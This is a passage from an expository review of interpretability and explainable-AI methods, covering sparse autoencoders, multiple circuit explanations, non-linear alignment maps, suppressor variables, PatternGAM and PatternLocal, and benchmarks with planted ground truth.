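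Using varied texts helps avoid the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results avoid it because the paper studies neurons that predict one particular next word and uses examples from at least two kinds of text. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly to only one kind of text.

Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders instead of reading single neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large set of patterns, with only a few active at a time. Researchers call these patterns features too, although they are not inputs to the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that different sets of patterns can rebuild the activity about equally well, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the patterns are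 the model's own concepts. It cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which automatic descriptions of such patterns scored highly even on random structure. In another 2025 study, by Kantamneni and colleagues, classifiers built on these patterns failed when the data changed.

The training texts also limit what such a method can separate. If every text about one topic is positive and every text about another is negative, no analysis of those texts can distinguish a pattern for the topic from a pattern for the sentiment. Joshi and colleagues see this as a reason to improve sparse autoencoders rather than abandon them, for example by training them on pairs of texts that differ in many ways.

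### Many explanations of one network

An internal explanation that scores perfectly on a fixed set of inputs may still not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, the same task as checking the form. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits, and 85 circuits performed the task perfectly on their own. They then searched for every consistent way to read each of these circuits' units as logic gates and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

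They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might implement each one. They found 159 such places with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

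Many of the 85 circuits presumably differ only in units that have no effect. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms passed the same causal test, so two researchers could each report a perfect result and still disagree about how the network works.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' results are more encouraging. In their largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three searches that used the same kind of words, yet the resulting circuits worked equally well. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. The connections common to all five conditions included the components that earlier research had linked to copying. These are attention heads that attend to the preceding word, and others that use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current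 sequence and copy what came next. The same mechanism therefore seems to have been present in the different circuits. Repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur is a practical way to find that mechanism, although the evidence comes from one copying task and a smaller test on grammar.

Some variety among interpretations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so there must be more than one. The form checker computes whether at least one box is ticked and whether both are, but we could equally say that it counts ticks, since h₁ + h₂ equals the number of ticked boxes.

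Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation needs only to be useful for predicting or controlling the model. This is reasonable if the competing explanations agree on every input that matters, but explanations that agree on all the tested inputs can still make different predictions about new ones.

### When any algorithm fits

The interchange test on the form checker assumed that Q was in a single unit. In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore first transform a layer's values with an invertible function, called an alignment map. They then swap some of the transformed values and transform everything back. They usually restrict the map to linear functions.

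Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test can become meaningless. If any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer retains enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Every output can be reached from every layer by choosing suitable values.
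- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, the map can work like a lookup table. Since a layer's values identify the input, the map can match the swapped values to the inputs they came from and return values that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires.

Experiments have also found such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about John and Mary, using an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent even for untrained models with random weights. With a linear map, accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

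The flexible maps had low accuracy on test sentences with names that had not occurred in training, so they had apparently memorised names rather than found a general mechanism. In a simpler task, accuracy for one deliberately odd algorithm never rose much above 50 percent with any map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Testing on different inputs can therefore expose some empty explanations, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map may be.

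One could allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, reporting that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. But some small networks trained on special tasks do, and researchers who search mainly with linear methods would tend to miss other cases.

### From tested prompts to new ones

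Even when we know the network's graph exactly, the average effect of a change depends on which inputs we average over. In the form checker, setting h₂ to 0 changes the decision only if both boxes are ticked. It therefore changes a quarter of decisions if all four kinds of form are equally common, and none if nobody ticks both boxes.

Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's three levels to this problem. If a component's activity predicts when a language model refuses harmful requests, that is an association, and the component may play no part in the refusals. If changing its activity makes the model refuse more often, the component has an effect on the tested prompts, but the change may fail against a new way of tricking the model. Joshi and colleagues report that edits to what a model has learned can stop working when someone merely rephrases the question.

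Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, researchers showed that disabling a circuit changed the model's behaviour, then called it "the" circuit, as though no other could produce the behaviour. The count depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

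Some counterfactual claims about a model's internals can be tested directly, so it is too pessimistic to call such claims largely unverifiable. To find out what the model would have output for a prompt if a particular internal value had been 3, anyone can set that value to 3 and run the prompt again. Doubt is justified when the claim is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, because nobody can test that without knowing which internal change amounts to recognising harm.

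*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests using internal analysis to improve generalisation, by finding the components that respond to unfamiliar inputs and training the model to rely on them. This requires unfamiliar inputs to test with and a reason to think later inputs will resemble them.

### The same network in two populations

Suppose researchers examine a diabetes network trained on the breakfast example and find an internal unit that computes

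$$G - 0.4\,C.$$

Patching could show that the network's decision depends on this unit and that carbohydrate intake affects the decision only through it. No importance score would provide that much information about the computation. The unit appears to correct for breakfast, and it does so in that population.

In another hypothetical population, breakfast has no effect on glucose, and 15 percent of patients again have diabetes. Patients without diabetes average 60 grams of carbohydrate and a glucose reading of about 106, while those with diabetes average 44 grams and about 146. Within each group, the two features are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 10. The best function for this population is practically the same as before, so the same network and weights would be right for it. But a small breakfast is now itself a sign of diabetes, so the unit combines two separate signs,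 breakfast and glucose, rather than correcting the glucose reading for the effect of breakfast.

Any experiment on the network would give the same result in both cases, whatever input and replacement value we used. We need data on patients to find out what the subtraction is for, and we need to know the causal structure to find out whether a different breakfast would change their glucose.

The same limit applies to repairing a model. Researchers could find and disable the part of a pneumonia network that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but to decide whether they should, they would need to know why those patients survived.

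## How can an explanation be tested for correctness?

Testing an explanation requires a case where the tester already knows the answer, and what the tester has to know depends on the question. For example, describing the unit that computes G − 0.4C as a correction for breakfast is right for one of the two diabetes populations and wrong for the other, and a tester who has only the network can't tell which.

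We need a model with a known formula to test whether a method finds the inputs the model uses, and data with associations we put there ourselves to test whether it finds features associated with the target. Testing advice about what to change requires a known SCM, because we need one to calculate what would happen to someone who followed the advice. König and colleagues ran such a test with a simulated Covid screening. Wilming and colleagues showed that faithfulness metrics also reward suppressors, so these metrics can't replace a known answer.

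### One model, two answer keys

Adding one feature to the two-feature classifier with the suppressor shows how far the answers can differ. The new feature, X₃, is a copy of X₁ with independent noise added. X₃ is associated with the target but adds no information beyond X₁, so the optimal classifier keeps its weights of 0.70 and −0.71 and gives X₃ a weight of zero.

| Feature | In the formula? | Associated with the target? | Gradient | Pattern |
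|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | yes | yes | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| X₂ (suppressor) | yes | no | −0.71 | 0 |
| X₃ (noisy copy of X₁) | no | yes | 0 | 0.91 |

The gradient gets every feature right if the formula defines the correct answer, and Pattern does if association defines it. Under the other definition, each method wrongly flags one feature and misses another. Ranking the two methods in a benchmark therefore requires first choosing which question matters. Wilming and colleagues suggest that in practice one could keep only the features that meet both criteria, which here leaves X₁.

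### Planting a rule in the model

Miller and colleagues tested circuit searches on a tiny network whose weights came from a known program, so the network is a benchmark with a planted rule. Someone who writes the rule by hand knows exactly what the model does, but such a model may be much tidier than a trained one.

Yang and Kim's 2019 benchmark for image models uses trained networks instead. They pasted objects onto pictures of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object's pixels should matter more to the first network than to the second. Wilming and colleagues point out that this defines importance to one model relative to another, rather than by a verifiable property of the data.

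The comparison is relative because the scene network may still respond to the object, for instance to discount the part of the scene that the object hides. A score above zero in that network isn't necessarily a mistake, but a method that gives the object the same importance in both networks has failed. The test is useful to a developer who wants to know what a model responds to, but it doesn't show whether a doctor could learn anything about a disease from a highlighted feature.

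### Planting an association in the data

The linear benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI* was designed for the doctor's kind of question. Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 by 8 pixels by adding up three components:

- a signal in the upper left and lower left corners, whose sign depends on the class;
- a distractor in the upper left and upper right corners, whose strength varies at random;
- correlated noise in all pixels.

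The correct answer is the set of pixels that contain the signal. The upper right corner is not associated with the class, but a classifier can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The team generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them.

The main measure was the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random signal pixel gets a higher score than a random non-signal pixel. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect, but the median AUROC of LIME and permutation importance was only around 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP gave the lower left corner, which contains only signal, much less importance than the upper right, which contains only distractor.

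A good model may use only some of the signal pixels, so the team wanted a second measure that would not penalize an explanation for omitting the others. They lowered the cut-off for "important" until a tenth of the unrelated pixels exceeded it, then calculated the share of pixels above the cut-off that contained signal. This measure still penalizes such omissions to some extent. Suppose there are 40 unrelated pixels, so that four exceed the cut-off. If 20 signal pixels also exceed it, the share is 20/24, or 83 percent, but if the model uses only five of them and the rest get low scores, the share is 5/9, or 56 percent. The two measures ranked the methods similarly.

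XAI-TRIS (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024) extended the approach to non-linear problems. Its images contain four-block shapes, like Tetris pieces, on a noisy background. In the simplest version, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other. In the XOR version, both shapes appear in every image, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other. In a third version, the shapes' position and rotation vary between images.

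The noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed. *EXACT* (2024), a platform that includes these tests, explains that smoothing creates suppressors. A background pixel next to the T then has noise similar to that of the pixels under the T, so a model can use it to remove noise from those pixels. Simple edge filters, which ignore the model, outperformed more advanced explanation methods on images with such suppressors.

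Text allows a cleaner test, because a writer can change a few words without changing the rest. *GECOBench* (2024) uses sentences that exist in a male and a female version and are otherwise identical. The model has to recognise which version it is given, so the correct explanation is the set of words that differ. Explanations improved as more layers of a pretrained language model were retrained for this task, even among models that classified about equally well. Words shared by both versions can't help to tell them apart, so importance assigned to "nurse", for example, would be a sign of bias from the model's pretraining.

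### Correcting the curves of an additive model

If most methods fail these tests because they ignore the data distribution, the obvious remedy is to put it back in. Pattern does this for linear models. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend it to generalised additive models, which add up a curve f_j for each feature. Their method, PatternGAM, replaces the feature in Pattern's formula with the value of its curve:

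$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_j(X_j),\, g(\hat y)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(\hat y)\big)}.$$

Here ŷ is the model's prediction, and g converts it to the scale on which the curves are added, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no target.

In the earlier example, where X₁ = Y + X₂² and the perfect model is X₁ − X₂², the curve for X₂ is a parabola. But the output equals Y, which is independent of X₂, so the covariance is zero and PatternGAM correctly gives X₂ no importance. This result depends on the model being good. If the model had learned to subtract only 0.5X₂², the output would be Y + 0.5X₂², and X₂ would get a non-zero score.

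A further step removes this condition. Because the curves can have arbitrary scales, PatternGAM also fits a separate logistic regression for each feature, with the value of that feature's curve as the only input, and multiplies the curve by the resulting coefficient. If a feature is independent of the target, its curve is too, so with enough data the coefficient is zero however badly the original model was trained. The corrected curve therefore satisfies the SAP. However, it is less informative about the model, because a feature the model hardly uses can have a steep curve if it predicts the target well by itself.

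The difference between the original and corrected curves can be informative. Clark, Wilming and colleagues give three examples in slides from 2026, using a model that predicts deaths in MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. The first feature predicts death by itself, but the model doesn't use it alongside the others. The second is a plain suppressor. The third is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction. The SAP alone would not have caught this third feature, which is the kind of variable Lubin described in 1957.

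Clark, Wilming and colleagues report significant improvements on XAI-TRIS over popular attribution methods and over reading the curves directly. However, some of them also helped make the benchmark, and they introduced a new version of the measure for the comparison. Freiesleben and König's complaint about methods that perform best on their inventors' own benchmarks applies here too, although the data are public and others can repeat the test.

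### Correcting a local explanation

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, do something similar for individual predictions by any model. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model near the case to explain, from LIME for example, with weights w. It then takes real training cases, counts those near the case more heavily, and calculates

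$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}(X_j,\, w\cdot X)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}(w\cdot X) + \lambda},$$

where λ stabilises the result when there are few nearby cases. The covariance is with the approximation's output rather than the target, because using the target would explain the task instead of the model.

Their illustration has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d, all with mean 0. The features are

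$$X_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad X_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad X_3 = d,$$

and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. A perfect model computes (X₁ − X₃)(X₂ + X₃), which equals s₁s₂. For a case with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the gradient of this product is (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor X₃ gets as much weight as X₂. But the approximation's output is

$$2X_1 + X_2 - X_3 = 2s_1 + s_2,$$

which doesn't contain d. Its covariance with X₃ is therefore zero, and PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (2, 1, 0).

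Gjølbye and colleagues state that this works for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole population. X₁ is a collider of s₁ and d. Cases near a given point have similar values of X₁, so among them a high s₁ goes with a low d, and the covariance with X₃ is no longer zero. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are normally distributed with variance 1, and the weight of a training case falls off with distance like a normal curve with standard deviation h. The suppressor's score relative to that of X₁ is then:

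| Width of the neighbourhood, h | Score of X₃ divided by score of X₁ |
|---|---|
| unlimited | 0 |
| 2 | −0.08 |
| 1 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.32 |
| close to 0 | −0.50, as for the gradient |

PatternLocal therefore removes a suppressor only if the neighbourhood is wide compared with the spread of the data. A wide neighbourhood does no harm here because the disturbance affects the features in the same way everywhere. When the effect varies across the data, the user has to choose between keeping the explanation local and removing suppressors from it.

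Even with an unlimited neighbourhood, PatternLocal doesn't satisfy the SAP as defined. X₁ is independent of the class, because s₂ is as likely to be positive as negative, yet X₁ gets the highest score. That score is sensible, since among cases with a positive s₂, high values of X₁ indicate one class. The method finds associations that hold near the case but may not hold across the population.

### How much PatternLocal gained

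On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in the XOR version. It mostly did so with moving shapes too, but there edge filters did as well or better when the noise was smoothed. In one experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, which is good evidence that its advantage comes from handling suppressors.

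A second test used real brain scans with three to five artificial lesions in each, either compact or irregular. A network learned to tell the two kinds apart, and the correct explanation was the set of lesion pixels. Explanations were scored on two measures, where lower is better. The earth mover's distance is how far the importance assigned to pixels would have to move on average to match the lesions, as a share of the greatest distance in the image. The importance mass error is the share of importance outside the lesions. It doesn't count missed lesion pixels, so a map that marks a single lesion pixel and nothing else has an error of zero.

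| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, top regions | Mass error, whole map | Mass error, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

On the whole map, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than the rest. Its importance would have had to move about 30 pixels on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients. PatternLocal had the shortest distance only when the comparison was limited to regions scoring above 0.9 out of 1. Even then, integrated gradients put less importance outside the lesions, though its results varied widely. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods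 on both benchmarks. PatternLocal did poorly partly because it, like LIME, scored patches of the image, which can't follow the outline of a lesion.

The researchers also tuned any settings each method had, including the width of PatternLocal's neighbourhood, to bring its maps as close as possible to the correct ones on a separate set of images. A hospital has no correct maps to tune with, so it may choose a worse width. The published version of the paper adds a test on recordings of brain activity during imagined movements, where Gjølbye and colleagues found the explanations physiologically plausible. That expert judgement can't show that the explanations were correct.

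### Does the answer key assume the conclusion?

Someone who thinks an explanation should describe the model can object that benchmarks with planted associations are circular, because they define importance as association with the target and then give low scores to methods designed for another purpose. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in the linear benchmark, one can even get the best possible map without a model, using only the covariance of each pixel with the class.

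The objection is right that a low score, such as LIME's 0.6, doesn't show that the method describes the classifier wrongly, and a developer looking for unused inputs can ignore the score. But the score does show that someone who uses LIME's map to find where the classes differ will often be wrong, whatever definition of importance they prefer. To check that a method also responds to the model, a tester could add a second model that ignores part of the signal and see whether the explanation changes.

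The XOR version of XAI-TRIS needs a different definition of a correct explanation from the linear benchmark. In both classes, the T is positive as often as it is negative, so no single pixel in it is associated with the class. The answer key consists of the pixels that are informative in combination. This is reasonable, but a method that strictly followed the SAP would mark nothing, and the benchmark would count that as a failure.

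### What artificial data leave out

Critics can also object that blocks on a noisy background have little in common with hospital data. Haufe and colleagues agree that such benchmarks can't cover all realistic conditions and provide only partial validation. The benchmarks are mainly useful for ruling methods out, since passing one proves much less than failing it. If a method marks the wrong pixels in a simple problem where we know the answer, its users need a reason to expect it to do better on a harder one.

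PatternLocal beat integrated gradients on the Tetris shapes but did worse than them on the brain scans when whole maps were compared. Edge filters did well on shapes with sharp outlines, but the regions they ranked highest missed the soft-edged lesions almost entirely. If rankings change this much between two artificial benchmarks, we can't expect them to carry over to real data.

The linear benchmark also simplifies the problem by always placing the signal in the same corners, so a method can succeed by producing the same map for every image. The local maps of the two best methods for neural networks looked much like their global maps and hardly resembled the image they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues don't claim that their figures hold for other data, and recommend that researchers in each field run simulations that resemble their own.

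### What people can judge

Real data usually come without a correct explanation, so researchers often rely on experts, who may mark the relevant part of an image in advance or rate explanations afterwards. Haufe and colleagues point out that experts may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern nobody knew about, or accept a wrong one because it looks familiar. A doctor who sees a high score for a feature unrelated to the disease may also dismiss a good model that was using the feature as a suppressor.

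The feeling of having found a pattern is also weak evidence, because annotators in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues saw patterns about as often for arbitrary combinations of neurons as for single neurons.

Experiments with a task are more informative. They compare how well people decide with the model's prediction and an explanation, with the prediction alone, and without help. Unlike tests on artificial data, they can show whether an explanation is useful to the people in the study. According to Haufe and colleagues, a growing number of such experiments find no link between explanations and better performance. In one experiment by Bansal and others, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Even if an explanation improved people's decisions, that would not prove it correct, because an arbitrary highlight could have the same effect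 by making people look more carefully.

### From a user's need to a tested method

Haufe and colleagues propose that developers of explanation methods work in six steps:

1. Find out what information users and other affected people need.
2. Translate these needs into formal problems and requirements.
3. Design methods that solve the problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
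5. Test them on data with known correct explanations.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

The order matters most for robustness, which many evaluations measure first. A method that always returns the same wrong answer is perfectly robust.

König and colleagues' work on recourse covers steps two to five, from a formal problem to simulations with known SCMs. But they didn't start by asking rejected applicants what they wanted, and some might have preferred the easier advice that only gets them accepted.

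Proofs and benchmarks cannot reveal a mistake in the second step, because both take the formal problem as given. Haufe and colleagues accept that it is hard to check formally whether a definition captures what people meant. They recommend that teams from several disciplines and professions agree on the definition while still talking to the people who need the explanation.
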